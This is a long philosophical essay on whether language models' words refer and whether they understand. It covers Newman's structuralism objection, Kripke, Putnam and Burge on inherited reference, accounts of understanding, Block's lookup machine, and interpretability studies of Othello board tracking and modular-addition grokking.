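Even a modest match between words and unlabelled images would matter for one of Bender and Koller's arguments. They describe a system that learns from a large amount of English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call this test "ridiculous" because nothing in the training data connects the words to the pictures. The matching experiments suggest that some of the connection may be recoverable from the structure of the text and the structure of the images, so its absence from the data doesn't prove that the system couldn't learn it. But no system in these experiments comes close to passing the test.

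### Does it help if only some relations count?

Søgaard thinks that results like these answer Newman because a language model's measure of distance, cosine similarity, is fixed. Nobody can choose a convenient relation after the fact, so a match between the model's layout and another is a real discovery. This seems right for two systems that each come with their own measure, since the matching could have failed and does fail for most wrong pairings. But fixing the relation inside the model doesn't fix which relation in the world it corresponds to. That relation can still be chosen freely, as Newman objected, unless somebody has already decided to compare the model with, say, how similar colours look to people. Søgaard adds that a model of the world consists by definition of interpretable relations, to which the objection doesn't apply, though McDermott might have asked who interprets them.

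It would help if facts about the world ruled out most of the relations. Merrill's physical properties would do this, as would what David Lewis later called natural properties, which mark real similarities among things. Having the same mass is natural in this sense, while belonging to my list of a spoon, the Moon, a battle and Bismarck is not. Newman considered an early version of this reply, which excluded "fictitious" relations that hold only by stipulation. He answered that one can nearly always replace a fictitious relation with a trivial but genuine one. If we name four events a, α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others and no other pair. Relations between colours based on the length of their names are of the same sort. To exclude these too, one has to say that only *important* relations count, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance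 as a basic feature of the world.

Lewis would answer that naturalness is a basic feature of the world, or near enough, and physics does seem to depend on something like it. This reply also limits Newman's argument, because if only natural relations count, a collection is no longer guaranteed to have every structure, and saying that it has a particular one is informative. Newman noticed this, and said that anyone who gave this reply would still need evidence that some structures are *not* set up by any relation of the favoured kind. The matching experiments give a little such evidence. They show that with a sensible measure on both sides, a rich structure fits very few things well, but not that it fits only one. Distance between villages is as natural a relation as similarity in colour, so naturalness alone wouldn't tell us whether x, y and z were about villages or colours.

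Another way to choose the relation is to pick the one that explains what the system does. Søgaard takes this idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A city map has the same structure as many things, but when someone uses it to get to the station, its correspondence with the streets explains why they arrive. Søgaard argues that language models use the distances between their vectors to draw inferences, and cites studies in which models whose vectors were arranged more like those of other languages or of knowledge bases also performed better. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that what counts as the best explanation depends partly on what the people explaining find simple, and that this is a poor basis for deciding what a system's states are about.

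Shea's proposal seems to me the most promising of these replies, because it doesn't need a list of privileged relations and would often give the answer we expect. It works best for a system that acts. If a robot uses its internal layout to sort fruit by colour, similarity in colour explains its success better than the lengths of colour names do. The explanation is less clear for a system that only continues texts, since it succeeds by matching what people write, and we may be able to explain that by the structure of their writing, without mentioning fruit. For the robot, as for the map, what the structure is about is settled only by how it is used. Newman's objection therefore still holds against the claim that relations among words are enough alone, though very little may need to be added to them.

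## Whether a word's history with other speakers matters

People get nearly all their words from other people, who were already using them to talk about things. Since the 1970s many philosophers have held that this history helps determine what a word refers to, even when the speaker knows very little about the thing. If they are right, a language model may not have to work out from the relations among words what "coconut" refers to, because the people who wrote its training data were already using the word for coconuts.

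### Referring to what one knows little about

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend, but it was actually Kurt Gödel who proved it. Luke has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand shaped like Luke's sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone.

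The example follows the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued in lectures in 1970 that names do not generally refer through descriptions in the speaker's mind. On his account, someone names a thing, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and a later speaker who uses it refers to the thing originally named. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that real words often have messier origins. But the account explains how someone who knows of Bismarck only as some German politician can still ask a question about him.

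It also conflicts with Russell's principle, even in Evans's weaker version, because Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel. Being the man people call "Peano" may count as a fact that Luke knows about Peano alone, but it is true only because other people's uses of the name already refer to Peano. If every speaker used the name just to mean whoever the others meant, it would refer to no one.

Putnam made a similar case for general words in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same inferences. Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. So two words can play the same part in people's reasoning but refer to different things. Mandelkern and Linzen reject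 the objection that "water" originally covered any watery liquid and that chemists narrowed its meaning. They reply that chemists discovered what water was without changing what the word meant.

Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when they use it. Putnam's explanation is that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for the trees that experts would call beeches.

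However, a word's history does not single out its referent by itself. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every water molecule contains an oxygen atom, so any causal chain that leads back to water also leads back to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because they too are near oxygen whenever they are near water. One could count only what chemists say about pure samples in their scientific work. But then one would have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to exactly those uses, given that chemists themselves use the word more loosely when they want warm water for a bath. Speakers seem to supply what is missing by treating water as a liquid they can pour and drink. If so, history distinguishes H₂O from XYZ, but something like the word's role is needed to distinguish H₂O from oxygen.

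### Deference and partial understanding

In 1979 another American philosopher, Tyler Burge, extended the argument from words to thoughts. He described a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but who tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong. According to Burge, the patient had falsely believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There, what he told his doctor would have been true, but he would have had no beliefs about arthritis.

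The patient seems to have the ordinary concept of arthritis while partly misunderstanding it. He takes the doctor to have shown him that he was wrong about his thigh, not that they had been talking about different things. This counts against the objection that he had a private concept covering both joints and thighs and simply chose the wrong word for it.

Deference can also give a word its meaning when the speaker understands it even less. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a woman, Sita, who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and can't tell whether the speaker meant an animal or a piece of sports equipment. When asked about it later, she says, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report means whatever the first speaker meant, even though she doesn't know what that is.

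Explaining how words refer is not enough to explain understanding. Søgaard objects that if contact with human text were enough for understanding, a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would understand language. He also compares two models that both predict "door" after "Benny slams the", one because it links doors with slamming and the other because it links them with Benny. Their training texts have the same history, yet the first seems to understand more. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept both points, because they claim only that a model's words may refer. Putnam thought that a competent speaker also needs at least a rough stereotype of the thing a word refers to, such as that an elm is a kind of tree.

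### A correct meaning from an unreliable informant

Burge's patient learned his word from competent speakers and still got it partly wrong. In 2002 the philosopher Dean Pettit described someone who gets a word right by luck. *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning* (Green, 2009) recounts the case. A traveller in Germany with moderately good German asks an elderly man on a bench what "Krankenschwester" means. The man correctly answers, "It means nurse," but he is senile, knows no English and says the same thing to every tourist he meets. The traveller now takes "Die Krankenschwester ist nett" to say that the nurse is nice, as any German would.

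Pettit held that the traveller understands the word but doesn't know what it means. Most philosophers think a belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge, even if the person had good reason to hold it. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock, for example, doesn't know the time. If the traveller nevertheless understands "Krankenschwester", then understanding a word doesn't require the kind of origin that knowledge requires. Pettit also imagined an English speaker who is struck by lightning in Munich and finds that the bystanders' German now makes sense.

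Brian Weatherson and Sennett replied that the traveller does know what the word means. They imagine him in a ballroom with six native German speakers and six people who speak only English, and ask how many people there know what "Krankenschwester" means. They think the natural answer is seven. Green doesn't share this intuition, since the traveller is plainly better placed than the English speakers but worse placed than the Germans.

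In Green's own view, the traveller does not yet know or understand what the word means. Suppose someone wins an unlabelled gadget in a raffle and correctly guesses that it attaches to the power meter on a bicycle. Before trying the gadget, they don't understand what it is for, although they are disposed to use it properly. A slip with the right instructions wouldn't help if the old man from the bench had been putting the same slip on every gadget he could find. After a ride or two, they would both know and understand what the gadget is for. Green says the same of the traveller and the word after a few conversations in which nobody looks puzzled. The person in Munich gets this kind of confirmation at once, because what the bystanders seem to be saying suits the situation.

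The gadget shows that a correct disposition doesn't always amount to understanding. But Green's view has an awkward consequence for the traveller's first conversation. When the traveller is told that the nurse is nice, he takes the speaker to have said that and answers sensibly. According to Green, he doesn't yet understand the sentence, but he will a few conversations later, even though he will take it in exactly the same way. It seems more natural to say that he understood it the first time, by luck.

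Guy Longworth described another case, in which someone in a laboratory correctly reads a real sentence among many strings that only look grammatical. The person could easily have been fooled, so perhaps they understand the sentence without knowing what it means. Green replies that people can see directly that their reading is right, just as they can know the answer to a sum surrounded by trick questions. This reply works less well for the traveller, who can't see that "Krankenschwester" means nurse just by looking at it.

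Other accounts of understanding make Pettit's verdict easier to accept. In *Understanding language*, Pettit (2003) proposes that understanding is typically a perceptual capacity, at least in native speakers, who hear an utterance as already having a content. In *Understanding what was said*, Longworth (2018) suggests that understanding what someone said is sometimes just entertaining it, which doesn't require knowing that they said it.

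If a language model uses "nurse" correctly, that is much less a matter of luck than the traveller's success, because most of the text it learns from comes from competent speakers, and training corrects it whenever it predicts their usage badly. So even someone who sides with Green would need another reason to deny that the model understands the word, perhaps that it has no beliefs for the training to justify.

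### Do language models inherit reference?

Mandelkern and Linzen apply Kripke's picture directly to language models. They respond to the objection that strings of symbols alone don't determine what they refer to by arguing that the strings in training data have histories. People wrote "Peano" to talk about Peano, and this can determine what the name refers to even if the model has no access to that fact. Luke has no special access to it either. Suppose a model learns from the article Luke read and produces the same false sentence. Its word "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name leads back to him.

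On this view the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't pick one out. The reply doesn't contradict Newman, because a word's history is not one of its relations to other words.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that models look more like Luke than like the ants, because models converse in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have shown that models belong to such a community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably say that Izzy refers to Peano. But Izzy is human, so readers will naturally assume that he wants to get out and means to talk about whoever other people are talking about, whereas it is disputed whether a model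 means to do anything.

On Kripke's account, a word's history with other speakers matters, but so does the speaker's intention. Ostertag points out that, according to Kripke, a person who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". Kripke's example was someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. A causal chain connects this use to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, because small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether a language model could have even this slight intention.

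Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's words can refer without the intention Kripke requires. He assumes that models have no mental states like ours, and asks only what their words refer to, not what a model means to refer to by them. As Millière and Buckner explain his proposal, Kripke's intention keeps later uses of a word in line with earlier ones, and a model's design does this too, because developers build it to reproduce the patterns in its training data. This is a good answer to the aardvark example, but it is less clear how it deals with names that many people share. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a model telling a man called Muhammad his credit score. If the training data mostly connects the name with a famous boxer, the model might seem to be talking about the boxer. Koch could say that the model continues the customer's use of the name in that conversation,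 but then the reference comes from the conversation as well as from the training data.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, and uses the intentions behind the model's design to explain how its outputs can still be true or false. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention. Millière and Buckner report that she appeals to children and to cases of involuntary reference, and argues that people can pass on a name's reference by mechanical repetition. If so, the name's reference changed because the aardvark's owner introduced a new one, not because they failed to intend to keep the old one.

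In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies like photocopiers and printing presses. A photocopy of a book means what the book means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Unlike photocopiers, models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences can still get their meaning from human text, because a model copies individual words and assembles them in ways that depend on what makes text intelligible.

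Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute this dependence with a thought experiment. Suppose people had written exactly the same texts in English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. Training would have produced the same model with the same outputs, so they conclude that the model responds only to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But the texts would have been just as intelligible in English*, so the example changes only what they mean. It is another Twin Earth case, and someone who believes in inherited meaning would expect identical outputs to mean different things in the two languages.

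### Names that a model coins

Inheritance can't explain a name that has no earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models seem able to introduce such names, such as names for parts of a picture they have made from keyboard characters. If a model draws a boat and calls one of its lines "Fred", no human has used "Fred" for that line before.

They respond by combining bibliotechnism with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. On this view, the model meant to name the line if that best explains its drawing and its later remarks about Fred. This solves the problem but gives up much of the comparison with photocopiers. Pepp suggests a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind, which a model might have through processing its inputs and its earlier output.

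Some new names may need less than either of these. If the model writes that it will call the lowest line of the boat "Fred", it picks out the line with a description made of inherited words, much as Russell thought people do with "Bismarck". It is harder to say whether the model has also named the line, because a random letter generator could produce the same announcement.

### What human feedback might add

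Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for the connection to the world in a model's internal states, a view Millière and Buckner also describe. A state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. One could say that the state represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To avoid this, many philosophers appeal to the state's function. If evolution selected the state for its part in detecting flies, it represents flies and is wrong when a bee triggers it.

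Pretraining selects internal states that help a language model predict text, which is a task within language. But training on people's preferences favours factually accurate answers, among other things, and so favours the states that contribute to them. Mollo and Millière argue that these states can acquire the function of tracking the world. On their view, a model doesn't need a camera to represent things outside language, and having one wouldn't be enough to guarantee it. However, people can reward only what seems accurate to them, so where they can't check the facts, training may select for states that track what people find believable.

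Patrick Butlin also gives chatbots a special status, partly because they can defer. As Søgaard describes his view, a chatbot must be ready to stop applying a concept to something when it learns that experts don't, like Burge's patient, who thought he had arthritis in his thigh. Søgaard replies that ordinary training on text already corrects a model in this way if the people who wrote the text count as experts.

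Søgaard's main objection is that if history matters, two identical models could differ in whether they understand language. Suppose a pretrained model already answers so well that further training on human feedback changes none of its weights. Only the version that went through this training would understand language. If people then copied both versions, only some of the copies would understand. Søgaard calls this absurd, and for understanding it does seem so. It is less strange for reference, since Twin Earth already shows that two speakers can match internally and refer to different things, just as a perfect forgery can match a banknote in every detail without being money.

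### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's lack of intentions is fatal to the meaning of its outputs. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of the right kind.

It follows that what they produce has no literal meaning. In support of premise 1, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which Sita sees something stuck in the window, thinks it is an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. They expect most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention helped to determine what her words meant. More generally, they argue, the same marks could belong to endlessly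 many possible languages, and something has to settle which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. The intentions needn't be conscious or sophisticated, since children have them too.

These examples show that intentions settle which of the meanings allowed by convention applies, but not that words without an intention have no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." They argue that without a speaker's intention, nothing settles who was wearing whose glasses, so a model that produced these sentences would have said nothing. But the sentences are ambiguous, not meaningless, and on each of the readings they discuss, somebody was wearing red glasses. Similarly, when a departure board automatically announces a delay to the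 9.15, nobody intended that particular message, yet it is false if the train is on time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the board's designers had such messages in mind. That seems right, but it means that the intentions need not be in the machine, as they already accept for photocopies.

They also deny that a word's conceptual role could supply its meaning. A model may draw every correct inference with "and", but an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on follows the same pattern. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it joins can be true or false. This resembles Newman's objection, and a word's history may help here too, because people have long used the sentences joined by "and" to state things.

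The case for premise 2 rests on how models process text. Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are frequent strings of letters that needn't be meaningful units. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that it can register that its data is language. They also argue that any beliefs a model has must be about tokens, because training rewards predicting tokens.

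The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the model starts with. Attention then revises that vector according to the surrounding words, as it did with "quarry", so the model can be in a different state after a question about flying mammals than after one about cricket. We can infer little about a network that has learned English from the fact that a similar one could have learned about proteins. Concluding that a model trained on tokens has beliefs only about tokens is the redescription fallacy again. The blogger anotherpanacea adds in *Denotation Without Answerability* that describing the brain only as neurons firing would leave out intentions too, and people have them.

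None of this shows that models have intentions. When Sita gives someone directions on the New York subway, she does so because she believes that the F train goes to West 4th Street. A model generates its words partly at random and may give incompatible answers to the same question on different occasions. Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside models by training simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Millière and Buckner report that such classifiers did worse than chance when tested on the negations of the same statements. The method may be at fault rather than the models, but this leaves little direct evidence that models have stable beliefs on which intentions could be based. Koch's and Pepp's accounts have an advantage here because they allow a model's words to refer without any intentions.

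## Understanding a subject: dependence, explanation and memorised answers

A person can use every word of an explanation correctly and still not understand what it explains. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm, 2011) discusses a man who knows that faulty wiring burned down his house because a reliable fire chief told him. But he can't see how faulty wiring could start a fire, so it seems wrong to say he understands why his house burned down. A student can likewise know from a teacher that force equals mass times acceleration without understanding the law. The philosopher Philip Kitcher observed that science teachers know this problem well, because students who can recite a law in a test may not be able to apply it.

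The man lacks some facts, but learning them may not be enough for him to understand the fire. Suppose a student learns a fuller explanation by heart from a fire investigator: worn insulation let two wires touch, a large current made them hot, and the heat set fire to the timber in the wall. The student believes all this, has good reason to trust the investigator and can repeat every sentence, including the ones with "because" in them. But the student has no idea whether the house would have burned if the power had been off that night.

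Some philosophers would say that the student understands anyway. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces the idea that understanding is knowledge of causes back to Aristotle. On this view, someone who knows that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions understands why their eyes are watering. This may sound right only because most people who chop onions know a little more about them than this. The student's case is a better test because the student has only the memorised sentences. Hannon also reports that many languages, including French, German and Russian, distinguish knowing why from understanding why, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the two really differ.

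### What the student has not grasped

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject requires grasping the explanatory and other relations that make a body of information coherent. On his account, the student has the information but hasn't grasped these relations. It is hard to say what this grasp adds. It can't just be belief in a further statement, because the student has already memorised that the current made the wires hot, and could also memorise a sentence about why currents do that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that Kvanvig never spells out what grasping involves.

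Stephen Grimm gives a more definite answer. He thinks that what we understand is a system whose parts depend on one another, and that grasping it means being able to work out how a change in one part would or wouldn't affect the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute a similar idea to James Woodward, who held that talk of "seeing" connections amounts to being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Unlike the student, someone who understands the fire can say that it wouldn't have started with the power off and that the colour of the front door made no difference.

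Grimm began by treating understanding as a grasp of causes, but people can understand why 2 × 2 = 4 even though nothing causes it. He therefore allows other kinds of dependence, such as the way a whole depends on its parts. The Encyclopedia questions whether this is enough to explain what it is to understand a whole subject. It is fairly clear what someone grasps when they understand why 2 × 2 = 4, but much less clear that understanding mathematics mainly means grasping how things depend on one another.

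Alison Hills breaks understanding why something happened into six abilities. In the case of the fire, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, put it in their own words, infer from the state of the wiring that a fire was likely, and name the wiring when asked for the reason. They must also be able to do the last two things in similar cases, such as one involving an overheated toaster. The student can name the wiring by reciting the explanation, but can't put the explanation in other words or say anything about toasters. Hills treats all six abilities as necessary but allows that people have them to different degrees. A practical advantage of her list is that a teacher could test each item.

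Christoph Kelp holds that understanding is a matter of knowledge and how well connected it is. A person's knowledge is fully connected when they base each belief on what really explains or supports it. The student relies on the investigator's word both for the belief that the wires got hot and for the belief that the heat lit the timber, so neither belief rests on the other. This seems the most exact diagnosis of what is wrong with the student's knowledge, and it doesn't depend on the metaphor of grasping. For Kelp, how close to the ideal a person must come depends on the context, so the student might understand the fire well enough to fill in an insurance form but not to rewire the house.

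Kelp also objects to accounts that base understanding on abilities. He imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but is entirely passive and never draws an inference. He thinks it would understand everything, in which case understanding doesn't require manipulating anything in one's mind. Defenders of abilities can deny that the being understands everything, since they already doubt that knowing more propositions is enough. They could also reply that the being might have abilities it never uses, just as a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play.

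The source of an explanation may also matter. Pritchard imagines someone asking why a house burned down, in a street full of people dressed as fire officers. All but one are impostors who would tell a false story. Pritchard thinks the person understands why the house burned down if they happen to ask the real officer, even though they could easily have asked an impostor. They don't understand if they ask an impostor who happens to guess right. Kvanvig allows more room for luck, because he cares about how a person's information fits together, not how they came by it. The source probably matters most to someone like the student, who has nothing else to go on. A person who already knows how currents heat wires can partly check an impostor's story.

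### Helpful falsehoods

Catherine Elgin's examples suggest that someone with false beliefs can understand more than the student, whose sentences are all true. A child of seven or eight who thinks that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, even though humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Copernicus wrongly thought that the Earth moves around the Sun in a circle, but his theory was a major advance on the one it replaced. Elgin concludes that a person can understand a subject to some degree even when their central beliefs about it are false.

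Kvanvig disagrees. He thinks someone can understand a subject despite false beliefs about minor points, but not about central ones. Without a limit like this, a conspiracy theorist whose false beliefs fit together would count as understanding world events. But under his rule, one false central belief removes all understanding of a large subject, however much else the person has right, and it isn't obvious which beliefs are central.

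Pritchard suggests a way to avoid the dispute. The ideal gas law describes a kind of gas that doesn't exist, but scientists who use it know that it is an idealisation, so they needn't believe anything false. This works well for the gas law but not for Copernicus or the child, who believed what they said. In their cases, Elgin's view that understanding comes in degrees seems more natural than denying that they understood anything.

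### Stored distances and a formula

Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One, LOOK-UP, stores a finite set of observed distances and returns the one that matches the time. The other, EQUATION, computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. In one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. The formula can do worse because it ignores the effects of air, which the stored observations include.

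The table below gives the formula's answers for four times, with invented observations of a light ball.

| Time | Formula | Stored observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 4.9 m | 4.8 m |
| 2 seconds | 19.6 m | 18.9 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 30.6 m | none |
| 3 seconds | 44.1 m | 41.2 m |

LOOK-UP would understand falling objects slightly better than EQUATION if understanding were just a matter of test scores, but EQUATION understands them better on an account based on internal models, because its formula represents how distance depends on time. Doubling the time of any fall quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP's stored distances roughly follow this pattern too, but LOOK-UP doesn't use it. Kvanvig and Kelp would presumably also favour EQUATION, since no entry in LOOK-UP's table supports or explains any other.

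An account based on abilities can also justify preferring EQUATION, because it has an answer for 2.5 seconds and LOOK-UP has none, but this reason is less secure. If a programmer programmed LOOK-UP to fill any gap with the average of the entries on either side, it would answer 30.05 metres for 2.5 seconds. That is close to the formula's answer and, for a ball falling through air, may be closer to the truth. Longer falls would reveal the limits of the patched table, but EQUATION also gets them wrong. For 20 seconds the formula gives 1,960 metres, far more than a light ball would fall through air.

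Woodward's test separates the two systems more clearly, but EQUATION passes only part of it. It can calculate what would happen if the fall lasted longer. It can also calculate that an object on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, would fall 3.2 metres in two seconds, but only if it can change the value of g. If the programmer has fixed g at 9.8, EQUATION can't answer questions about the Moon, and neither can LOOK-UP. Neither system can predict the effect of thicker air.

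The formula is also one of Elgin's useful falsehoods. A physics student who knows that it leaves out air resistance can use it for a cannonball and distrust it for a feather. EQUATION applies it to both. So the student understands falling objects better than either system does, though a test only about cannonballs wouldn't show the difference.

If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to actual falls through air. Chen and colleagues think this might justify saying that it understands those falls, though not gravity in general.

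Accounts that treat understanding as a kind of knowledge are harder to apply to machines, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing beliefs with other representations that have similar explanatory content. A case of Daniel Wilkenfeld's, which Hannon recounts, offers some support for this. A skilled investigator works out that a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, but a cover-up reduces his confidence to about 30%. He still has a detailed and correct model of how the failure would cause the explosion. Wilkenfeld thinks the investigator understands why the shuttle exploded without believing the explanation. Hannon doubts it, since the investigator wouldn't give the right answer if asked. He does seem to understand *how* a failed seal would destroy a shuttle, and a system without beliefs could perhaps have that kind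 of understanding.

### Block's machine

LOOK-UP fails as soon as someone asks about a time it hasn't stored. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine with no such gaps. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to some length, say an hour. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It could explain the house fire in fresh words, discuss toasters and say what would have happened with the power off, because the programmers have thought of these questions. Block took the example to show that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

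The machine is a serious problem for anyone who identifies understanding with the ability to give the right answers. It seems to have all six of Hills's abilities, and no unfamiliar question can make it fail within the hour. If we accept that it understands, it is hard to say what was wrong with LOOK-UP except its size. The alternative is to require that the answers be produced in the right way, which makes understanding depend partly on internal processes. Kelp's account implies that the machine does not understand, as most people expect, because none of its stored lines is based on any other. Any understanding seems to belong to the programmers, who had to work out which replies made sense.

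Nobody could build such a machine. If a person had only ten sensible things to say at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10³⁰ conversations. A language model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers in which to store everything it has learned. A model that can talk sensibly about almost anything must therefore do more than look up whole conversations. Søgaard made a similar argument about inferences. But the model might still answer many individual questions from memory, or by some simpler method.

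Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a test in which an early language model called BERT had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't be barred from full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored nearly as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

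### Evidence from inside models

If right answers can come from memory or from clues like these, it helps to look at how a model produces them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels of it, each with its own kind of mechanism.

At the conceptual level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing through features, which are directions in the space of its internal activity. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's earlier models. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. To test whether the feature affected the model's behaviour, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and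 asked the model what its physical form was. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The second level is understanding the state of the world, which involves connecting features in ways that match the facts. In a simplified picture, a large weight leads from the bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco, so activity in the first produces activity in the second. A single link like this is not much better than an entry in LOOK-UP. Beckmann and Queloz give a more impressive example, a model that keeps track of a changing situation.

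Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each player places discs to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs change colour, so you can't tell who holds a square just by remembering who played there. Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They also excluded from training all games with a particular opening, which accounted for a quarter of all possible games. The model learned to produce legal moves, even in games with that opening.

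The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best had an error rate of only 1.7%. But these probes were small neural networks, so they might have been working out the board from scattered clues that the model never put together. Nanda and colleagues addressed this worry with much simpler probes, which only multiply the activity by fixed weights and add up the results. Such probes had failed to tell black discs from white, but they could tell almost perfectly whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Recording the board this way is sensible if the same rule has to work for both players.

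Both teams also changed the model's record of the board, for instance by switching the colour of a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This comes close to a direct test of Woodward's question, since changing one part of the system produced the right changes elsewhere. The model relied on its record less towards the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules of thumb work well enough when few squares are left. A board with 64 squares is also much smaller than the city the taxi-route model had to learn. That model's implied map contained impossible streets, so it would be unwise to rely on it for a way around a closed road.

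### A network that learns to add

At the third level, which Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, a model replaces many separate facts with the rule that connects them. Their main example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the researchers showed the network only some of them.

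At first the network behaved like LOOK-UP. It soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its score on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. It happened only when the training also penalised large weights, and so penalised storing thousands of separate answers.

By examining the network's weights and switching off parts of it, the researchers worked out its method. It treats each number as an angle around a circle, so that adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. It finds the result with the formulas from school trigonometry, such as

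cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Angles repeat after a full circle, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and a + b, which is highest when the two coincide.

With one circle the scores are too close together, because a step of one number is only about 3 degrees, which hardly changes the cosine. The network therefore combines the scores from five circles, on which the same step turns through different multiples of that angle. The table shows this for 55 + 71 with three circles, using multiples chosen for illustration.

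| Possible answer | Step × 1 | Step × 2 | Step × 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 70 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

It is hard to distinguish 13 from 14 using only the first circle, or 13 from 70 using only the second, but the total clearly separates 13 from both.

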